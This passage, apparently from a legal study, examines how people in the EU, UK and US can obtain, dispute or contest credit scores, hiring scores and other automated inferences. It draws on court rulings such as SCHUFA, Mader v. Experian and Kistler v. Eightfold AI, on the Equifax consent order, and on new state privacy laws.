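In the loan example, a judge could read the whole formula and tell the tenant only that the debt ratio counted most against them and that the model ignores rent. This would probably do the lender very little harm. Langenbucher and Bauer similarly observe that explaining one score seldom lets anyone reconstruct the system behind it. Cases are harder when a person claims that the weights themselves are wrong, because they cannot argue this well without seeing them. Recent-ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that consumers still have no right to get protected information directly from the company, but welcomes the ruling as a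 first step in a traditionally very secretive field.

### The conclusion or the procedure?

People can obtain a score about themselves as personal data, contest it as a decision when others rely on it strongly, and demand an explanation good enough to let them contest it. Wachter and Mittelstadt's 2019 reading of the Court, that data protection law protects people only against bad input data, is now too narrow.

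None of the four rulings, however, establishes when such a challenge must succeed. Article 22 requires a person at the organisation to intervene but contains no test for whether the score should change. The Court did not consider whether OQ or CK was likely to pay. If the lender's reviewer considers the rent receipts and refuses again, these judgments do not make the second refusal unlawful.

The tenant might do better to argue that the lender broke one of the GDPR's general principles. In SCHUFA, the CJEU confirmed that these principles apply to automated decisions and that the organisation must be able to prove that it complies. Data must be accurate, adequate and relevant for their purpose. The tenant could argue that three inputs are not adequate for judging someone with a short credit history and a long record of paying rent. The tenant could also argue that the lender, which lacks evidence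 about applicants below the threshold, has not shown that its statistical method is appropriate.

A data protection authority would hear this complaint first. The Court held that national courts must fully review the authority's decision, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that they could check only whether the authority had dealt with the complaint properly. A judge could therefore examine whether the scoring was lawful.

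But these are still arguments about data and methods, and a tenant who won one would usually get a new assessment rather than a loan. They also don't help an applicant who gets a wrong result from a sound method.

### Attempts to correct an inference directly

Norway's data protection authority made a bold attempt to have an inference corrected. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate Organization (IBO), which runs a school-leaving diploma in about 150 countries, cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and used a model to calculate grades for more than 170,000 students. Cyndecka's *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* describes how the model combined a student's coursework, the grade their teachers had predicted, and the "school context". The school context was based on the school's past results and was the same for every student there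 taking a given subject at a given level. Two students with identical coursework and predictions could therefore get different grades if they attended different schools. Many students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted and lost university places.

In August 2020 the Norwegian authority sent the IBO a draft order to correct the grades. O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* lists the order's three grounds. The grades were unfair because they depended partly on how other people had performed, the method was not transparent because the IBO had not disclosed how much weight it gave each factor, and the grades were inaccurate because a school's past results might not reflect a student's ability. Tobias Judin of the Norwegian authority objected that students had been put into a segment according to their school's history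 "even though all students are different" (University of Bergen, *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*).

The Norwegian authority's finding of inaccuracy went further than the Court had gone in Nowak's case. Cyndecka correctly cites that ruling as confirmation that the principle of accuracy applies to the assessment of academic work. But the Court's examples of inaccuracy were all recording errors, whereas the IBO had recorded exactly what its model produced, and the authority objected to the model's conclusion. The Court's test of purpose gives this objection some support, because a grade is supposed to measure a student's own performance, and a grade that depends on other students' results does this badly. Since nobody had sat the exams, the authority could not say what the right grades were and could only require the IBO to reassess the students more fairly.

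The IBO had until 21 August to reply, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), but it acted sooner. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) reports in an update of 17 August that the IBO had reviewed its results and promised that nobody's grade would go down. The Norwegian investigation may have contributed, but so may student protests around the world and the collapse of a similar grading system in England that month. The case is therefore weak evidence that a regulator can force an organisation to change its conclusions.

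From 2017 Austria's national postal company, Österreichische Post, used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour. One man discovered that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a particular party, which he found insulting. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing this information about him but did not award the €1,000 he wanted in damages. In 2023 the CJEU held in his case, *UI v Österreichische Post*, that a person is entitled to compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if they have suffered damage, though it need not be serious. For this man, stopping the processing was arguably better than correcting the label, because to correct it he might have had to tell the company how he really voted.

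In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to let drivers see the scores it gave them for their probability of committing fraud, and to explain its automated decisions. In a parallel case, drivers took Uber to court after it deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed these cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation. The rulings gave drivers information they could use to challenge the companies' decisions, but did not lower any driver's fraud score.

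### New rules on credit and AI

Lawmakers have since added more specific rights. EU countries had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data in assessing their creditworthiness. The consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, express a point of view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision on the loan.

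This fits the tenant's case better than Article 22 of the GDPR. The assessment need not be fully automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having a loan officer take part. The right to a review also expressly covers the assessment, which is the inference. The lender must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, which makes it easier to argue that six years of rent payments count. But the directive doesn't oblige the lender to change its decision, and it does not cover mortgages. It would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not a credit agreement.

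Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision but gives people fewer rights. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals and many tools for hiring and education. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. To contest the decision, the person would need a right under another law, because Article 86 does not include one.

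The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation in Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. The delay would cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. The right to an explanation could therefore take effect before it clearly covered any system.

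The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify automated refusals, though applicants would keep the right to contest them.

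### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. Since February 2026, British organisations have been freer to make fully automated decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about any significant decision made this way and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

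These safeguards apply only if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". An organisation judging this has to consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, so the safeguards may still apply if a loan officer simply approves whatever the score suggests. British courts can consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU. The tenant could use the new safeguards against a British lender that refused the loan automatically. To use them against a credit bureau that produced the score, the tenant would first have to persuade a British court that calculating the score was a decision.

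## Can a credit dispute reach the score?

The American system for credit disputes is much older than Europe's rules on automated decisions, but Congress designed it for the records behind a score. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, amid anger at companies that sold files on people to lenders, insurers and employers. According to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide by the American privacy group EPIC, these companies' investigators collected gossip about people's drinking and sex lives, and sometimes invented damaging facts. One of the companies, Retail Credit, later changed its name to Equifax and is now one of the three national credit bureaus, with Experian and TransUnion. The Act gave people the right to see their files and have false entries corrected.

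### The dispute procedure

Suppose the loan applicant who has paid off a car loan lives in the United States, and a credit bureau's file still shows the loan as open. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what happens if the applicant disputes the entry.

1. The applicant tells the bureau which entry is wrong and can enclose evidence, such as a letter from the car lender. The bureau cannot charge for this.
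2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the company that supplied the entry, here the car lender, and passes on all the relevant information it has received from the applicant.
3. The bureau investigates. It has 30 days from receiving the complaint, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more relevant information in that time. It can stop early if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous, but it must give its reasons.
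4. If the entry is inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the bureau corrects or deletes it.
5. The bureau sends the applicant the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing.
6. If the dispute remains unresolved, the applicant can add a short statement to the file. The bureau can limit this to 100 words if it helps the applicant to write it. Later reports that contain the entry must mark it as disputed and include the statement or a summary.

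A correction can change the score indirectly, because the next score calculated from the file will use the corrected debts. After a deletion, the applicant can also have the bureau notify lenders that received the report in the previous six months. But the procedure does not require a lender to reconsider its refusal.

The tenant with six years of rent receipts gets less help. The Act lets people dispute the accuracy or completeness of any item in the file, but if the file contains nothing about rent, the tenant has no item to dispute. The right to add a statement also depends on a dispute about an entry, and a scoring formula would not use a 100-word statement anyway.

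### Disputes in code

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the largest credit bureaus, settled a case against Equifax. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) gives the agency's findings, which Equifax neither admitted nor denied. Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. For most disputes about debts, it sent the lender an electronic form with one or two numeric codes for the type of complaint, sometimes a short description, and any supporting documents. The lender replied with a two-digit code indicating whether the entry was accurate or should be changed or deleted. Equifax accepted the vast majority of these replies without reviewing them.

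People who complained online could choose from descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the codes. Equifax staff did not look at most documents submitted online, contrary to company policy. They also rejected otherwise reliable documents that showed only part of an account number, under unpublished rules. Equifax told some people by letter both that it had verified the entry as accurate and that it had deleted it. A deleted debt could return to the file when a lender sold it to a new collector.

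The CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, lists a $15 million penalty. The order also required Equifax to consider consumers' documents and to check lenders' answers for contradictions. These changes would do little for the tenant, but they would help the applicant with the car loan, since a two-digit code is enough to report that a loan is paid off.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described one dispute in *Reyes v. Equifax Information Services* (2025). In August 2019 Mary Reyes reported more than $2,500 of suspicious charges on a Citibank credit card. Citibank concluded that the charges were valid because someone had made them with the card's chip, which it said nobody could copy, and Reyes still had the card. Reyes stopped paying. Her lawyer wrote to Equifax three times, each time citing an account number that Citibank had replaced. Equifax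 replied to the first two letters that the old account was not in her file. But it also received two fraud referrals about the new account from another bureau. It sent Citibank three coded requests in all, and Citibank confirmed its information each time.

In August 2020 a lender refused Reyes a home improvement loan. Her Equifax report listed four negative factors: a serious delinquency, how recent it was, the amount owed on delinquent accounts, and the number of such accounts. A single unpaid card could explain all four. The underlying dispute was over who had made the charges. Citibank had already decided that, and asking it again by code was unlikely to change its answer. The court ruled for Equifax, which had correctly reported an unpaid account belonging to Reyes, and held that people cannot use the dispute procedure to challenge the validity of a debt. Reyes and Citibank eventually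 settled.

### How often a dispute changes anything

The best-known measurement of errors dates from 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission, another consumer protection agency, reported on 1,001 people who had checked their reports from the three national bureaus with expert help. About 26 per cent found at least one error that might matter, and 21 per cent got a report changed after disputing it. The score changed for 13 per cent, and 5 per cent moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. So about three in five of the people who got a correction also got a different score, and about one in four moved to a better category.

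People can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards complaints to the companies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, or 88 per cent of the complaints it received. Around 5.1 million were about the three national bureaus. Of all the complaints about reports, companies closed 51 per cent with only an explanation, 40 per cent with relief other than money, such as a corrected entry, and 0.02 per cent with a payment. Almost all the rest received an administrative response, which companies use, for example, when they suspect fraud.

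Complaints on all subjects rose from about 352,000 in 2019 to more than 6.6 million in 2025, but errors did not necessarily become 19 times as common. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single submission. The CFPB also attributes some of the growth to credit repair firms, advice on social media and AI tools. Mondaq's *Credit Reporting* points out that bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, but that a chatbot can help people write each one differently.

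The bureaus also used standard wording, and some of their replies were identical or nearly identical to more than 1,000 others, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). About 90 per cent of people who complained about a bureau said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it. Experian's records showed about as many earlier disputes, but Equifax confirmed only about 37 per cent and TransUnion about 30 per cent. By mid-2025 all three were taking more than 50 days on average to answer.

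The share of complaints that led to relief may also have fallen sharply during 2025. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026) reports that, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren, companies were closing only 5 per cent of all CFPB complaints with relief as of November. The CFPB's average for the whole year was about 37 per cent, though the two figures may count different things.

National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Paying $15 Million For Consumer Dispute Failures* reports that the CFPB sued Experian over what the agency called "sham investigations" two weeks before the Equifax settlement. The agency has since become more concerned with the number of complaints. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) quotes the agency's description of the system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" and reports a proposal to cut the complaints team by 40 per cent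 from its size in early 2025.

### Scores outside the file

Even a perfect investigation would not normally examine the score. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* (section 1681g) gives people the right to see all the information in their files except "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". Congress created a separate right to the score in 2003. On request, a bureau must supply a current or recent score, its date, the range of possible scores, and the name of the company that provided the score or the file behind it. The bureau must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. If the number of recent credit enquiries lowered the score, the bureau must include it, even as a fifth factor.

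The score a person receives may not be the one the lender used, and the bureau has to warn them of that. The definition of a credit score also excludes mortgage ratings that combine credit records with other facts, such as the size of the deposit. A ranked list of factors does not show how many points each one took off, so nobody can recalculate the score from it.

The dispute procedure covers items "contained in a consumer's file", and section 1681g does not require bureaus to keep scores in their files. A bureau that sells another company's score need not explain it further or process a dispute about it, but must tell the person how to contact the developer. This exemption does not apply to a bureau that develops or modifies the score itself. The Act defines a file as all the information about a person that a bureau records and retains, so a person could try to dispute a bureau's own score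 if the bureau had kept it. But the bureau could avoid this argument by calculating a new score for each request and not storing it.

### Facts that anyone can verify

Courts have also narrowed what counts as an inaccuracy. Michael Mader borrowed $18,000 in 2008 to study at a seminary and filed for bankruptcy four years later. In 2013 the bankruptcy court released him from "all dischargeable debts" without deciding whether the student loan was one of them. Experian still listed the loan in 2019, with $20,890 owing, and Mader sued. Whether the loan was dischargeable depended on whether it came from a "program" funded partly by the government or a nonprofit organisation. The lender's documents conflicted about the funding, and courts disagreed about what counted as a program.

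In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), the Second Circuit, an appeals court in New York, held that Mader could not bring this claim under the Act. The Act does not define accuracy, so the judges consulted a 1971 dictionary, which defined it as "freedom from mistake or error". They concluded that the Act concerns information that is "objectively and readily verifiable". Finding out whether Mader still owed the money would take individual attention and legal reasoning. The judges added that bureaus must sometimes apply settled law, for example when a bankruptcy order clearly cancels an ordinary consumer debt. They also suggested that Mader could take the dispute to the lender, which knew the loan best and had its own duty to report accurately.

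A later case shows that the same test may also protect the lender. In March 2022 Kemonty Harvey took out a loan from USAA Federal Savings Bank to buy a Tesla from a supposed dealer in North Dakota. USAA sent the dealer $54,518, but the car never arrived. Harvey reported the fraud within days and eventually stopped paying. He disputed the debt three times through the credit bureaus, and USAA confirmed it each time. He alleged that he lost a home loan because of the entry.

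In *Harvey v. USAA Federal Savings Bank* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed Harvey's claims under the Act against the company that had supplied the entry, but let his state-law claims continue. Whether Harvey had to repay a loan for a car he never received depended on how to read the contract, and the judge thought it unreasonable to expect a layperson to work that out in response to a credit dispute. The ruling relied on *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (2025), in which the region's appeals court excluded questions that need "complex fact-gathering and in-depth legal analysis".

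The CFPB once argued for a broader duty, with no exception for legal errors. In *Credit reporting companies and furnishers have obligations to assure accuracy*, a post it has since archived, the agency objected that companies could describe almost any error as a legal question. The courts have partly accepted this point, because a dispute that raises a legal question can still pass the test if the answer is easy to check. But they have not adopted the broader duty.

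### What the test means for a forecast

Neither judgment was about a score, so applying the test to one takes some inference. The following table gives the probable results for six objections the loan applicant might make.

| Objection | Evidence that would settle it | Would it probably pass the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The car loan is paid off | A letter from the car lender | Yes |
| The bureau has mixed up two people's files | Identity and account records | Yes |
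| The report wrongly infers that the applicant does not own a home | A land registry entry | Yes |
| The computer applied the formula incorrectly | Repeating the calculation | Yes, for someone who has the formula |
| People with these inputs repay more often than 71 per cent of the time | Repayment records for many similar borrowers | Probably not |
| Six years of rent payments point to a higher chance | A judgement about which facts matter | No |

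Only the last two objections challenge the prediction itself. An applicant might be able to prove that the estimate is too low for people like them, but they would need data on other borrowers and some statistics, which looks like complex fact-gathering. Calling the score misleading instead of false would probably not help, because the judge in Harvey's case applied the same test to both kinds of complaint.

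The test is sensible for disputes about debts, because a bureau's staff cannot hold a trial over every unpaid bill and a court can decide whether Mader or Harvey owes the money. But courts do not ordinarily rule on whether an applicant's chance of repayment is 0.71 or 0.85. If a bureau refers the tenant to the company that developed the score, section 1681g does not require that company to consider the rent receipts.

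Extending the existing dispute procedure to scores would not work. A bureau must delete a disputed entry that nobody can verify, and a score is a forecast, which nobody can verify when the lender uses it. Read literally, the rule would let anyone remove a low score by disputing it, however good the model was. A workable right to contest forecasts would need a different standard, such as whether the model considered the relevant evidence.

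### A wrong score from correct records

The Equifax settlement also covered a fault in how scores were calculated. On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that ran scoring models. Some models use inputs that depend on the date, such as how long ago a person was 60 days late with a credit card payment. The new code measured these from a fixed date instead of the current one, so the server applied scoring formulas, including FICO's, to the wrong values. The fault lasted until 8 April.

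Suppose the same thing happened in the loan example, and the server measured each person's credit history only up to a date two years in the past. An applicant with the correct debt ratio of 18 per cent and four years of credit history should score 1.5, which means a 0.82 chance of repayment. The faulty code would count only two years of history, lowering the score by 0.4 and the chance to 0.75. The lender would refuse the loan even though every debt in the file and every weight in the formula was right.

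Equifax found that the fault lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, including about 139,000 who lost 25 points or more. The CFPB found that thousands may have been offered worse terms. In a separate error that March, Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. People could see those duplicates in their reports, but someone whose score was wrong because of the date fault could have checked every account and found nothing to dispute.

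The CFPB treated the wrong scores as a breach of the duty to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy" in credit reports. In the agency's view, then, the Act can reach a score when the calculation goes wrong. The case suited that argument because anyone could get the right score by rerunning the formula with the right date. It gives weaker support to a claim that a correctly calculated forecast is unreasonable. Equifax settled, so no court ruled on the point.

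### Reasons for a refusal

An American lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice. If it relied even partly on a credit report, the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires it to disclose the score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors behind that score. The notice must also name the bureau and explain that the applicant has 60 days to request a free report and can dispute what is in it. It must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it.

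A different law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to give those reasons. The lender must state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, either in the notice or on request, and cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the rule suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. It also allows lenders to choose the reasons in different ways, such as comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants.

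The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a denial. Suppose people who just pass the 0.8 threshold score, on average, 0.3 more than the applicant for credit history, 0.2 more for debt ratio and 0.08 more for income. The main reason would then be a short credit history. If the comparison is instead with all applicants, who average 0.2 more than this applicant for credit history, 0.4 more for debt ratio and 0.16 more for income, the main reason would be the debt ratio. Both lists of reasons would be accurate, but they would lead the applicant to check different data for errors.

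Rent would not appear on either list. If a lender uses a scoring system, the commentary requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. This prevents lenders from inventing plausible excuses, but the notice will not include relevant facts that the model left out, so the tenant would have to work those out from what is missing.

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published guidance telling lenders that they could not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying their own model was too hard to understand, and that ticking the nearest reason on a standard form was not enough if it was not the real one. Such guidance does not bind courts, and the agency can easily withdraw it, as it did with 67 other guidance documents and policy statements in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the guidance. It comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which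 makes an exception for complex models.

### SCHUFA's redesigned score

In 2023 the CJEU held that the German credit bureau SCHUFA could be making automated decisions when it calculated scores. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score, to be introduced in 2026, that people can check for themselves. The score runs from 100 to 999 points and is based on 12 criteria, including payment defaults, the age of a person's oldest credit card and oldest bank contract, recent credit enquiries, and instalment loans taken out in the past year. Each criterion earns a set number of points, and people can look up their points and add them up.

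This would make a fault like Equifax's much easier to find. If SCHUFA measured the age of a credit card from the wrong date, the cardholder could compare the points with the published table and see that they were too low. An American who receives four ranked factors cannot make this comparison. The table also shows what SCHUFA leaves out, so the tenant could see that rent payments are not among the 12 criteria.

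A person who can recompute their score still can't change the formula. They can use the GDPR to correct the date on which they opened an account, or to have someone else's default removed from their file, but they have no right to choose how many points an old credit card should earn. Someone who has always avoided credit cards might reasonably argue that not having one is weak evidence of whether they would repay a loan. SCHUFA could answer that it applies the same table to everyone and that the criterion predicts repayment across millions of people.

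A challenge to the weights would therefore have to concern the whole table. A person could complain to a data protection authority that a criterion has no proven statistical relevance or that the law forbids it, and if the complaint succeeded, the points would change for everyone. One of the criteria SCHUFA announced was how long a person had lived at their current address. Since section 37a of Germany's data protection act now bans the use of addresses in scores, SCHUFA would have to drop this criterion or show that length of residence is not address data.

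The tenant's objection is harder to fit into the table. Someone reviewing an automated refusal under section 37a could approve the loan because of the rent receipts, but could not add points for rent without departing from the 12 criteria that make the score checkable. The tenant might get the loan and still have the same score when applying to the next lender.

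## Do laws outside Europe let people challenge scores beyond lending?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that employers use to choose staff, as well as credit reports. In January 2026 two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI under that part of the Act. Eightfold's software scores applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. The issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is whether a hiring score falls under the same rules as a credit report. Several American states have also passed laws on profiling and automated decisions that do not depend on the outcome of the case.

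### How Eightfold scores an applicant

The applicants' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) describes what Eightfold calls its Match Score, relying mostly on the company's own marketing and engineering posts. The score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and the software produces it in three stages.

1. A language model compares the applicant's work history with the job description by meaning, not just by shared words. It can recognise, for example, that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.
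2. The software calculates more specific features. These include the overlap in skills, how the job fits the applicant's past and likely future job titles, how likely the applicant is to join a company of this kind, and how closely they resemble the hiring manager and high-performing employees in the same job.
3. A model combines the features into a prediction. Developers trained it on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job, all with known outcomes.

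Employers then see a ranked list. According to the complaint, they typically look only at people near the top, so many applicants lose their chance before anyone reads their application. Because a ranking has no fixed threshold, an applicant whose score rises from 3 to 3.5 after an error is corrected may still go unread if 50 others scored 4.

Eightfold emphasises that its score rates the fit between a person and a job, not the person alone, so the same applicant could score 4 for one job and 2 for another. It is less clear what the score predicts. Eightfold's engineers write of ranking candidates by "likelihood of success", but the company's marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of the outcomes in its training data. A model trained on those outcomes predicts whom employers will choose, and employers may choose badly. A rejected applicant could accept that prediction and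 still dispute that it measures how well they would do the job.

### Is the score a consumer report?

The Act's broad definition of a consumer report includes any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, among other things, if a company uses or expects to use it to decide whether the person is eligible for a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. Credit bureaus are the best-known example, but companies that run background checks also qualify.

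Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs, through web addresses that included Eightfold's name, and did not get an interview. She does not know her scores. She claims that Eightfold compiled a report on her, partly from outside sources such as social media profiles and location data, without giving her the notices and the chance to dispute it that the Act requires. She therefore does not have to prove that her scores were too low, that the software is biased, or that any prediction was wrong.

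Eightfold denies the allegations. It argues that the Match Score is not a consumer report and that the company is not a consumer reporting agency. It also says that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Another possible defence is that the Act exempts information solely about a company's own transactions or experiences with the person.

Whether the statute applies depends largely on where the data came from. A supplier whose program only processes applications the employer has received looks like any other software company, but one that adds facts from elsewhere looks more like an investigator. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau drew roughly this line in 2024, when it suggested in guidance that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it used data from public sources or other employers to generate scores,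 or collected data about people to train a scoring algorithm. The agency withdrew the guidance in 2025, so the court must interpret the statute without it. According to the complaint's description of its privacy policy, Eightfold takes professional data from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub to build profiles. This supports the applicants' case, although Eightfold could reply that people put their profiles on those sites for employers to see.

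An earlier case in the same federal district supports that reply. In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015), a judge rejected a claim that LinkedIn's reference searches, which showed employers the people who had worked at the same company as an applicant, were consumer reports. LinkedIn was publishing work histories that its members had chosen to share. But LinkedIn did not rate anyone in those searches, whereas Eightfold evaluates the information and sells the result.

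TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that the suit stretches decades-old laws and that legislators, rather than courts, should decide how far a developer's responsibility goes. But Congress wrote the definition broadly, and the complaint quotes a member who worried in 1970 about people being reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in a machine.

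The case moved from state to federal court, where on 4 August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's request to dismiss it. She had not ruled about a month later, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

### What applicants would gain from winning

If the Act applies, job applicants could object to a report while the job may still be open. A lender, by contrast, can refuse a loan first and leave the borrower to dispute the credit report afterwards. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their permission. Before it rejects anyone because of the report, it must send them a copy and a summary of their rights.

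The copy would probably have to include the score. The right to see a bureau's file excludes scores, but the employer's duty to send a copy of the report has no such exception, and here the score is a central part of the report.

The right to dispute a report's contents would help with some objections more than others. Suppose a report says that an applicant left a job in 2021, has no experience with databases, is an introvert, and has a Match Score of 2.5. She actually left in 2024, which a letter from the employer would prove. The missing database experience is an inference, but she could disprove it with a certificate or a record of her work. No document would settle whether she is an introvert, which is one of the labels the plaintiffs object to, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). She cannot disprove the 2.5 either, because it is a forecast.

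The appeals court rulings that limit disputes to readily verifiable errors do not bind a federal court in California. If that court took the same approach, the applicant could correct the date and probably the database experience, but could not directly challenge the label or the score.

She would still be better placed than the tenant whose lender has no field for rent, because a language model can process almost any relevant fact in a work history. Completing her profile could therefore change her score without a change to the model. But the Act doesn't require Eightfold to calculate a new score after a correction, or the employer to reconsider a rejection. If the company broke the Act wilfully, an applicant could also claim between $100 and $1,000 in damages without proving a loss. California's similar law provides for at least $10,000. Those sums might persuade a company to comply.

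Applicants who want to challenge the model itself have so far done better with discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court has allowed claims that another hiring company's tools disadvantage people by race, age and disability. In June 2026 the judge let one applicant argue that the tools treat employment gaps as a sign of disability, because such gaps can result from medical leave. The applicant is objecting to what the software infers from an accurate work history. Only people who can connect such an inference to a protected characteristic can object this way, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegation is true.

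### Minnesota's right to question a result

The Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, comes closer to a right to contest an inference. It applies when an organisation uses profiling to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether to provide housing, education or health care. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. The person can then:

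- question the result of the profiling;
- learn the reason that the profiling led to the decision;
- learn, if feasible, what they might have done to get a different decision, and what they might do to get one in future;
- review the personal data used in the profiling; and
- if the decision was based on inaccurate data, have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

Suppose the tenant with six years of rent receipts applies to a large letting company in Minnesota, and the company refuses the application because its own model predicts late payments. The tenant can ask why, and the company might answer that the main reason was a short credit history and that a guarantor would have changed the result. The tenant can also check every input and find that the company recorded nothing about rent.

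The duty to re-evaluate may not apply, because it covers only inaccurate data and the file correctly records a four-year credit history. The tenant could argue, as under the GDPR, that the missing rent records make the file inaccurate for its purpose, since the Act requires that purpose to be taken into account. If that argument fails, the tenant has to rely on the right to question the result. The Act does not define "question", require a person to review the result, or specify when the organisation must change its conclusion. A letting company could plausibly comply by listening to the tenant and repeating its reasons.

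The right is more useful for challenging an inference that has become an input. If the company bought a label saying that the tenant smokes and fed it into its model, the tenant could prove the label false and demand a new decision, whether someone had recorded the label or inferred it.

The exceptions exclude many of the decisions that people most want to challenge. The Act does not cover banks, credit unions or insurers, or data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates. It lists employment opportunities among its significant decisions, but its definition of a consumer leaves out people acting in an employment context, and it exempts data about job applicants, so a Minnesotan in Kistler's position could not use it against an employer. The Act generally applies only to organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 Minnesotans a year, or of 25,000 if they earn more than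 a quarter of their revenue from selling data. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so a person who gets an uninformative answer can complain but not sue.

### Connecticut's narrower version

Connecticut amended its privacy act in 2025, effective 1 July 2026, and borrowed much of Minnesota's approach. Where feasible, people can question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and review the data. They can have a decision re-evaluated after a correction only if it concerned housing. Connecticut also left out Minnesota's duty to explain what the person could have done differently.

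The amendments go further in one respect, because they expressly include inferences in the right of access. A person can ask an organisation what it has inferred about them without first being refused anything. This matters for labels, such as an estimate of someone's health, that an organisation might use without ever making a decision the person would notice.

The attorney general enforces the privacy act, which again leaves out job applicants. Connecticut covers them in a separate law, SB 5, signed in May 2026. From October 2027, employers that use automated technology to deal directly with applicants or employees must disclose this to them. The law firm Epstein Becker Green advises employers to give written notice of the product's name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and how it assesses that data. Applicants who read such a notice will know more about what to contest, but the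 notice does not oblige the employer to consider an objection. Employers also cannot defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the assessment.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act treats an inference as personal information if an organisation draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, including preferences, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence, abilities and aptitudes. Eightfold's privacy policy uses almost the same list, so the company evidently expects the definition to cover some of its inferences. The state's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that people can obtain inferences that an organisation generated internally, even those based on public sources, though it need not reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm.

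Unlike the Minnesota and Connecticut acts, California's act has fully covered job applicants and employees since 2023. It lets Californians ask organisations to correct inaccurate personal information, which includes inferences. This right should therefore cover a false statement such as "has no database experience". Applying it to a score of 2.5 is harder, because the Act does not define an inaccurate forecast.

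New regulations on automated decisions give people more rights from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if the organisation has someone who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. When the regulations apply, people can ask how the technology works and what result it produced for them, and they can opt out of it.

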